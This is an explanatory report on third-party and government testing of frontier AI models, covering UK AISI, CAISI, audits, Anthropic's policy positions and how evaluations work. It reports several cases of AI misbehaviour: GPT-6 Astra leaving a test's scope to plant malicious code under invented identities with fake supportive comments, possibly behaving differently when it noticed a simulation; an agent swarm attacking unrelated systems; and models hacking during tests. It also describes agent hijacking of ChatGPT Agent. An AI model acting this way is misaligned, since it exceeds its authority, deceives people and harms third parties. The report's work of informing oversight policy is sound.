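# Third-party testing of AI models and the case for government testing bodies

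## What third-party testing means and which bodies do it

Third-party testing of an AI model is testing by people who neither built the model nor answer to the company that did. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for weak safeguards, meaning the refusals and filters that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Since 2023, developers and policymakers have argued over whether such testing should be a normal part of releasing the most capable models, known as frontier models, and whether governments should do it.

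In a recent example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with its own technical staff, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a series of simulations before its public release. The institute ran the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, and gave it a cybersecurity exercise to complete. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside the exercise and carried out a full supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into a simulated open-source project of the kind that other software depends on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It typically submitted the code for human review under invented identities, and sometimes posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out full attacks in 6.3% of runs. When the institute told Astra more plainly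 that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 on the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour.

The institute's findings appeared in sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its risks and is dated 3 September. The institute published its own 32-page report on 28 September. The report's main caveat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI made the decision to release the model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* noted that UK AISI does not approve or ban models, but tests them and shares its findings with the developer.

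### First, second and third parties

Industries with a longer history of inspection classify checks by who carries them out. In first-party checking, a company examines itself. For an AI developer, that means tests by its own safety staff and perhaps an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists several ways to staff such a team, from using only employees to outsourcing all the work. An outsourced team that reports only to the company is still doing first-party checking. A second party has a stake in the company's business, typically as a customer inspecting a supplier's factory, while a third party has no such stake.

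Governments are hard to place in this scheme, and some authors call their testing "second-party". That label has some basis, since the institutes work under agreements with the developers, and a government may also be a customer for the model it tests. In the wider usage they are still third parties, because they did not build the model and do not answer to its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pre-deployment testing (testing before public release) by the British and American institutes as an example of what third-party assessment can achieve. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) has a similarly broad definition, which includes any outside party that assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies a model or system.

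Third-party testing matters because a developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, since it wants to release the model, often by a certain date. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside testers have the credibility insiders lack, but often cannot see enough of what insiders know to judge the risk. They write that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. The term "third-party" therefore means only that the tester is outside the company, and doesn't indicate how much the tester could see.

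### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People also use several easily confused words for the examination itself. Suppose a company has trained a new model and published rules for itself. Under these rules, it will run a fixed set of biology tests before any release. If the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the company will hold it back until its safeguards reliably block such requests.

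An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The testers give the model graded biology tasks, usually with the safeguards off, and count how many it completes. They try to bring out its full ability with good prompts and tools, which is called elicitation, because a low score might otherwise reflect a poor test. An evaluation can also measure what a model tends to do without being asked. UK AISI's work on Astra measured this with the classifiers off, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often a member of the public would see such an attack.

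Red teaming tests whether a model's safeguards can be broken. Testers turn the safeguards on and try to get past them, for example by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A successful attack shows the developer a specific hole to close, but a failed one is weaker evidence because a more inventive attacker might still succeed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes red teaming of a whole product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts the AI from its user's task, and the attack worked about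 half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

An audit checks whether a company followed its own rules. The auditor of the imaginary company needs its records at least as much as its model, to see whether staff ran the biology tests before the release and whether anyone moved the threshold once the scores came in. An audit doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous, since a company can fail for skipping a test on a harmless model or pass with a dangerous one because its rules were lax. An audit is therefore only as good as the standard it applies, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge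 that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

Definitions of testing and auditing vary. Miranda Bogen, who started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, that she had heard two or perhaps three definitions of an audit at that event alone. They ranged from checking characteristics of models on the chips themselves to verifying corporate practices. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. Their "frontier AI audit" combines the two and depends on deep access to non-public information, so their auditor would often test models as well as read files. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outside assessors who check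 whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions from those who apply independent methods. A rule requiring "an audit" could therefore mean anything from a review of paperwork to months of experiments on the model.

### Who the testers are

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the US, do much of the public testing. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply it with versions whose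 safeguards they have reduced or removed. As of May, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and bills to give it that standing had not passed.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, a Californian research group, measure how well models carry out long tasks on their own and study whether the models could escape human control. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI alongside UK AISI.

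Private firms, such as the security company Irregular, test AI models for a fee. OpenAI calls Irregular a third-party safety partner. In August 2026, Irregular found another case of a model hacking during a test, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

University researchers build public benchmarks and probe models already on the market, but they rarely have a formal channel to the developer. At a Stanford workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, one participant said he reported flaws by writing a paper and posting it online. He was unsure whom to tell, since a flaw in one company's model also affects every business that builds on it.

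A developer may use several of these at once. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described both a network of outside red teamers who look for new risks and separate assessments by specialists, including the government institutes.

### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Most of these arrangements are less than four years old. The main steps in Britain and the United States were these:

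- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, gave the White House the same promise.
- November 2023: Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration began to set up a US institute of the same name.
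- August 2024: The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- February 2025: The British body changed its name to the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- May 2026: CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the two from 2024.
- June 2026: President Trump signed an executive order asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
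- September 2026: Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) covered in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- December 2026: The six agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

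The 2023 promise named biosecurity and cybersecurity as risks to test for, but it did not say who the experts would be or what would make them independent, and it did not commit the companies to do anything if the results were bad. The two institutes filled the first gap by giving the companies somewhere to send their models. In the United States, none of these steps yet requires the companies to act on bad results, because every step depends on their consent.

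The new names signalled a change of emphasis more than a change of work. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the American renaming as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Yet Tom's Hardware found that the centre's core task remained much the same, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. The June 2026 order added another public tester, the National Security Agency (the US signals intelligence service), which is to run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

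The September accord shifted attention from models to companies. Its signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, are to hire auditors, form internal safety teams and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The auditor's task is also loosely worded. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House phrase "to monitor model safety", which an auditor could read as an instruction to test the models or merely to inspect the company's procedures.

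### Four views of what should come next

Two of the four main positions in the debate concern who should do the testing. One favours government institutes, which can test in classified settings and do not depend on developers for their income. The other favours private auditors under public licence, which some proposals call independent verification organizations. Brundage and colleagues are close to the second position. They doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility, and they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

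The other two positions differ on whether testing should be compulsory. Supporters of voluntary testing want developers to keep submitting models by agreement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, favours evaluations led by the National Security Agency "in voluntary partnerships" with developers, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended his country's voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A month after that report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the institute's first exclusion from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In October Narayan said that the institute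 was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but conceded that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Others instead want testing backed by a public authority with the power to block a model's release. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told reporters that the June order was not enough and that reporting and monitoring should be mandatory. But compulsory testing alone does not create a power to block, because a law could require a company to hand over its model and still leave it free to release the model after a bad result.

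Whether the government or a private body does the testing is a separate question from whether testing is mandatory. Warner favors voluntary government testing, but a legislature could also require every frontier developer to hire a licensed private auditor.

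## Why developers asked for outside testing

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has argued for outside testing since 2023. It set out its main case in a post of March 2024, *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. Put in order, the reasoning has five premises:

1. General-purpose models do not fit rules written for a single use or a single industry.
2. When a developer tests its own model, the result rests on the decisions of one private company, and the public does not broadly trust it.
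3. Testing has to reach everyone who builds frontier models.
4. Other important industries, including food, medicine, cars and aerospace, already work under safety standards and testing.
5. Some dangers involve classified knowledge, so only certain governments can judge them.

Anthropic concluded that frontier AI needs third-party testing, that the law will eventually require some form of it, and that governments should run a small part of it themselves.

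### General-purpose models, trust and reach

Anthropic called frontier models "everything machines". A law on medical devices covers a diagnostic program and a law on lending covers a credit model, but one frontier model can give medical advice, draft a loan letter and write code. Every product built on the model inherits some of its abilities and faults, so testing the model checks many products at once. That is a good reason to test models, but products still need their own tests because some dangers appear only in the finished system. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, for example, mattered because that system could operate a computer. Anthropic therefore presented its regime as a complement to sector rules. A developer could test a general model alone, so the models' generality has no bearing on who should test them.

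The argument against leaving testing to developers is that outsiders cannot know whether a company is being honest when it writes its own test, marks it and decides what counts as failing. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests its models for misuse and accidents and releases only those that pass. It wrote that such policies were not enough, because each depends on one company's decisions about itself. Four months later, in a letter on a California bill, Anthropic (2024) added that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

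Non-governmental testers can also help with this. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes by Anthropic in the public version of the report. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's claims with an outside opinion, and the review seems to have had some effect.

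Outside testers can still depend heavily on the developer's employees for skilled work. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to a US government agency in June 2023, describes the company's work with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was testing whether a Claude model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic's main lesson was that the auditors still relied on its staff, who knew best how to bring out the model's abilities. The company suggested that developers and auditors exchange staff, and acknowledged that the conflicts of interest would need to be addressed.

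Voluntary tests also miss any company that declines to take them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November 2026 that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This supports a legal duty to be tested, which only a government can impose, but it doesn't support having the government do the testing.

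The number of developers such a law covers depends on its threshold. Anthropic wanted the 2024 regime to cover only a narrow set of the largest systems, to avoid putting small companies at a disadvantage. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds keep costs down for small firms, but they would exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, which leaves open part of the gap that universal testing is supposed to close. Anthropic conceded that the computation needed may fall, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense. It had already argued in its 2023 comment that rules should be based on what a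 model can do, because computation is a poor proxy for danger.

### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Amodei had compared AI with cars and aeroplanes before the 2024 post. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that near-future models would be useful machines that could be lethal if badly designed or misused.

In food, medicine, cars and aviation, the law sets safety requirements instead of leaving them to the maker. The comparison with these industries supports doing the same for AI, but it gives less support to the idea that outsiders must run the tests. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking of new aircraft to the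 manufacturers' own employees. These systems work, when they do, largely because someone outside the company wrote the standard and can enforce it. Crash test standards, for instance, limit the forces on the dummy, so it is clear whether a car has passed.

AI had no agreed standard of this kind when Anthropic made the comparison. Anthropic had written in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) that the field lacked widely agreed methods for measuring the risks of AI systems, and had asked Congress to give NIST more money to develop them. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to learn what bad behaviour a model was capable of without releasing it widely. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a car.

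The comparison with drugs and aircraft also fits badly with Anthropic's reason for wanting new rules, which was that a frontier model has no single use. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions and doses, and an aircraft type within stated operating limits, but testers can only sample what people will do with a frontier model. The comparison works best for narrow questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, because testers can at least agree in advance on what would count as failure.

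In 2024, Anthropic proposed developing the standards through practice. Companies would make trial runs, sometimes overseen by an outsider, to find out which tests worked. Anthropic warned that a test that was easy to run but measured safety badly would achieve nothing, while one that measured safety well but was hard to run would favour rich companies. It wanted to begin at once anyway, because it expected the work to take years and thought a major accident would probably bring hasty rules that were stifling and ineffective. This is a reasonable argument for experiments, but a weaker one for making a particular test compulsory before the experiments have produced one that people trust.

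### What only a government can judge

Only one of the five premises, the one about classified knowledge, is a reason for the tester to be a government body. A tester may need to know which technical obstacles still stop real attackers in order to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret, so developers cannot use it to test their own models.

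Anthropic still expected private companies and universities to develop the vast majority of tests, and suspected that governments would carry out relatively few. Even this small role may not require government, because a private contractor with security clearance could also handle secret material. Access to such material matters little in testing for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's control. Testers there mostly need knowledge of the models, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that almost all red-teaming talent was inside private AI companies. A government that wanted to run these tests would first have to hire or borrow such people.

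### A fast screen, then expert tests

To keep testing affordable, Anthropic proposed two stages. Companies would first run fast, automated tests on their own systems. These would cover many risks and lean towards false alarms, since missing a danger could be far worse than doing some extra work. A model that set off an alarm would go on to a slower test, in which human experts would probably try to bring out its full abilities. If testing showed that a model could speed up work on a bioweapon, the developer could remove that ability from the public version or restrict it to customers with verified identities. The developer would also tell the relevant government agencies.

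The following numbers are invented and serve only to illustrate how the stages work together. Suppose that developers produce 200 model versions in a year and that 10 of them are dangerous. The screen catches 95% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The experts confirm 90% of the dangerous versions that reach them and wrongly fail 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are:

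| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Sent to the experts | 9.5 | 38 | 47.5 |
| Failed by the experts | 8.55 | 1.9 | 10.45 |
| Passed at either stage | 1.45 | 188.1 | 189.55 |

The experts test about 48 versions instead of 200, so the screen saves them roughly three quarters of the work. Four in five of those 48 are harmless, because the screen is set to allow more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful versions.

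The regime misses 1.45 of the 10 dangerous versions. The screen lets through 0.5, and the experts wrongly clear the other 0.95. If the experts had tested all 200 versions with the same accuracy, they would still have missed 1, so the screen adds only 0.45 to the misses. Improving the experts' accuracy would help more than making the screen more cautious. If the experts confirmed 95% of the dangerous versions they tested instead of 90%, the misses would fall to about 0.98 with no extra versions to test. If the screen instead caught 99% of the dangerous versions but flagged 40% of the harmless ones, the misses would fall only to 1.09, and the experts would have 86 versions to test.

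All this assumes a very good screen. In its 2023 comment, Anthropic warned that running an evaluation only once, or with only the access an ordinary customer gets, is not enough for highly capable models. Many models can do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, and a fast screen leaves little time for it. If the screen caught only 70% of the dangerous versions, the two stages together would miss 3.7 of the 10, including three that the experts would never see.

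The companies would also run the screen themselves. In the example, about 152 of the 200 versions never reach the experts. Most of the regime would therefore be self-testing unless an outsider also checked that the screen was sound and that the company had run it properly. Anthropic's plan included such checks, with third parties auditing companies' testing procedures as well as administering tests.

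### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's demands did not become steadily stricter. In June 2023 it asked the US government to require external red teaming before advanced systems could be released. Either a central body such as NIST or researchers with access to the model would do the testing. Anthropic wanted good red-teaming services to exist before the requirement took effect. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, its summary of the same proposals, also suggested a risk threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards, the developer would halt its release and notify regulators.

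A month later, Amodei went further in his Senate testimony and asked for a law that would require all models to pass tests before deployment. He accepted that this could slow AI development substantially and said that the slowdown might be necessary.

By March 2024 Anthropic wanted only a small set of mandatory tests, for cases where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and the gain in public safety outweighed the burden. It was cautious because regulations pile up and are hard to remove once passed.

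That July Anthropic declined to support SB 1047, a California bill, unless legislators changed it. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models assess their risks before release, subject to third-party audit, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state could penalise a company for falling short of safety standards before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that a new state agency might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own scaling policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It preferred to let companies write and publish their own safety plans, and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

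Legislators then removed the proposed agency. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could now meaningfully help prevent serious risks, but it still had concerns about enforcement through auditing. One was that another state body could set binding requirements for private auditors, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. In the year that Anthropic published its main case for third-party testing, it also resisted parts of a bill that would have given outside checks legal force.

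In 2025 Anthropic concentrated on transparency. In March it commented on a draft report to California's governor, pointing out that frontier developers were not required to have a safety policy, publish one or document their tests. It asked for light-touch disclosure rules. In September it endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill, citing lessons from SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025).

In June 2026, Anthropic called for compulsory independent evaluation. Under its framework, a developer would have six months after the law passed to engage at least one qualified evaluator to examine its models and review its risk report. Anthropic wrote that ideally a government agency would be able to do this work, and could eventually replace the private evaluators. In 2024 Anthropic had also wanted tests for election integrity and harmful discrimination, but the framework covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks,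 loss of control and the automation of research that could make the other three worse.

Amodei explained the timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so an early law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Based on the company's experience with its own scaling policy, he thought that requirements that mattered little could easily take up 95% of the effort of following a fixed list, while the list might omit some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. Politically, disclosure rules and similar measures "felt like all that was possible".

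Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's mind. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei took this as proof that AI models now had consequences for national strategy. He believed that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He proposed a regime modelled on agencies such as the FAA, in which AI models would be tested by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

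This account explains Anthropic's caution in 2024 and 2025 better than its position in 2023, when Amodei asked Congress for tests that models would have to pass. Mythos Preview is strong evidence that the cyber danger is real, but much weaker evidence about the framework's other risks. It also did not expose a failure of self-testing, since Anthropic itself reported the model's abilities. The case for an outside tester still depends on the 2024 arguments about trust and about reaching less forthcoming companies. Anthropic also admitted in the framework that a mature set of independent evaluators did not yet exist, so the law would create demand for a service still in short supply.

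Amodei went further in September, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and cited faster progress in AI and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations they license would carry it out. Amodei had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023, but he now also wanted evaluators inside the companies and a government power to stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

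### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would have to obey these rules but could also profit from them. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before the listing, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

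Testing costs burden a rich company less than a small one. The rules could also favour developers that keep their models on their own servers, as Anthropic does. These developers can respond to a bad result by adding filters or cutting off particular users, but a developer that lets people download its model loses most of that control. In its 2024 post, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not an impartial actor" on open models because it mainly develops proprietary ones. It wanted legitimate third parties to define the misuses that tests should look for. The admission covered only open models, but the same conflict of interest affects Anthropic's views on which risks to test for and where to set the thresholds.

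Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The thresholds in the June framework count against the first charge, because they exempt small competitors and put the burden on Anthropic and a few other large developers.

A large developer may also want formal rules because they limit what the government can do to it. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. By October the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model and bar any other federal body from suspending one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal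 affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue later, and that Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

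## The case for government testing institutes, and how they work

Supporters of government testing make four arguments. Governments have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that is needed for good tests. They take no fee from the companies they test, and they are accountable to the public. Finally, so few companies build frontier models that a single office could test them all.

### Secret knowledge, fees and public authority

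OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists strengths of the US government that the company thinks no private firm can replicate: classified intelligence, secure computers, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack, and the ability to coordinate with other governments.

Secret knowledge matters both in writing a test and in marking it. Whoever writes a biology test has to know which steps in making a weapon are hard enough to stop attackers, or the test will measure skill at steps that anyone with a textbook can manage. Whoever marks it has to know whether the model's answer would work. Trying the answer in a laboratory may be illegal or too dangerous, so the marker may need results that a government already holds. A good test like this is also sensitive, because a list of the hard steps would help an attacker.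 The testers may have to run it on classified computers.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made a version of this argument in November against relying on private testers. He thinks they can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is weaker than his point about capacity, since private contractors can also hold clearances.

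A government testing institute has the secret knowledge held by weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies only if they share it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that CAISI would need clearances for its staff and channels through which other agencies could pass it secret data. Khan thinks that neither yet exists in usable form, and that sharing the intelligence may prove much harder than gathering it.

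Unlike a publicly funded institute, a private auditor has a reason to please the developer that hires and pays it. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would slightly weaken this distinction by letting CAISI charge large developers fees on top of its public funding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. But a developer could not withhold a fee set under federal law and pay a more lenient tester instead, so the fee threatens independence much less than an auditor's contract does.

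Public authority matters because test results alone can't determine how much danger is acceptable. If a model makes a novice somewhat more likely to succeed with a pathogen, someone has to decide whether the model's benefits justify the added risk. If a government makes that decision badly, voters can remove it. OpenAI itself has written that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.

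ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes its crash-test data. Drivers trust the results in large part because they can look them up. A government that tests in secret still has its legal authority, but it gives the public little reason to feel reassured.

### Five developers

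Khan's case for a government tester starts with how few companies there are to test. OpenAI's plan would have private assessors, certified by CAISI, do much of the checking. Khan compares this with FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, which uses private assessors to inspect providers because officials could not handle the volume. She argues that this reason mostly disappears with roughly five frontier developers. Congress would have to create an industry of qualified AI auditors from almost nothing, and a body to certify them, to inspect a handful of firms.

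She thinks a government assessor could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. No developer would pay it, and the work would stay close to the classified data.

CAISI's record gives Khan some support. By May 2026 it had averaged about two evaluations a month since its first agreements, so a small office can handle that many, at least if the evaluations are modest. A compulsory regime would probably require deeper tests, and Khan concedes that the volume could grow as developers produce more versions and use more of them internally. She thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable, but objects that OpenAI treated the private route as the default without arguing for it.

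The figure of five also depends on which developers are included. CAISI had agreements with five developers in May, but Meta was not among them, and CAISI also has to track Chinese models. Khan's argument holds up fairly well even if the true number is ten, but it would fail if cheaper training let dozens of companies build dangerous models.

### A government test, step by step

Institutes work in different ways, but their tests usually go through the same stages. For example, a developer might hope to release a new model in six weeks.

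The developer first needs an agreement with the institute. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI's agreements are memorandums of understanding that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Confidentiality is a large part of these agreements. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, would as introduced exempt whatever a company hands over from freedom-of-information requests and forbid the government to publish it without the company's consent. It would also stop any federal, state or local authority from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would make companies more willing to share, but a regulator could learn of a serious problem from the testers and be unable to use the information.

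Next, the developer gives testers access to the model, ideally in two versions: one with its safeguards reduced or removed, for measuring ability, and the one the public will get, for red teaming. Testers may need more than the model itself. The American AI Security Act, a bill by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would also make developers hand over information about training, their own safety tests and their release plans.

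The testers then choose which dangers to look for. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The House committee's bill adds radiological and nuclear threats, along with work on the model's own security, such as protection against people who try to copy it, tamper with it or hide malicious instructions in the text it reads. UK AISI also examines what models do without being asked, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Fraud, discrimination and invasion of privacy are largely missing from these plans. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal also leaves them out, though they are the harms that most existing AI regulation covers. An institute that tests only for catastrophes therefore cannot certify a model as safe in the everyday sense.

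Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software around it that supplies tools and lets it work in many steps. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of CAISI's duties and described what running an evaluation involves. Testers have to experiment with different setups to find the one that brings out the most ability. They then comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because they can't tell from the score alone whether the model reached a right answer by trying every possibility or failed because the question was faulty.

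Suppose the imaginary model, with the best setup the testers can find, completes 45 of 100 hacking tasks. Officials cannot tell much from that number alone. If the developer's previous model completed 42, the release changes little, but if it completed 10, banks and hospitals may need a warning. Testers can also give the same tasks to human specialists. If the 45 tasks take a specialist ten minutes each, the model saves an attacker some time, but if they take two weeks each, it can replace scarce experts.

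In biology, testers usually try to measure "uplift", the extra success people have because of the model. One way is to give two groups of novices the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A trial like this takes weeks and needs volunteers, so it is hard to fit into the six weeks before a release. Testers more often rely on written questions and expert judgement, which are faster but are weaker evidence of what a novice could do in a lab.

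The testers report what they find to the developer, which can then fix it. For instance, CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Fixing problems is harder when the tests are classified, because the institute can share the details only with employees who have security clearances. The developer may learn that its model failed without learning which answers were dangerous.

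The last step is publication, though not all results are published. UK AISI published its own report on Astra, and developers often describe government tests in their models' system cards. CAISI used to publish some evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The administration stopped it from publishing them in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why.

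The decision seems inconsistent with the government's own budget papers. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* measures CAISI's performance by the number of evaluation reports published. The submission promises eight in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029, if Congress grants more money, and only four or five a year otherwise. The House committee's bill would leave publication to the director's discretion.

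### CAISI

CAISI's parent body, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate companies. That suits an institute that depends on developers' goodwill, and the commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. But Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

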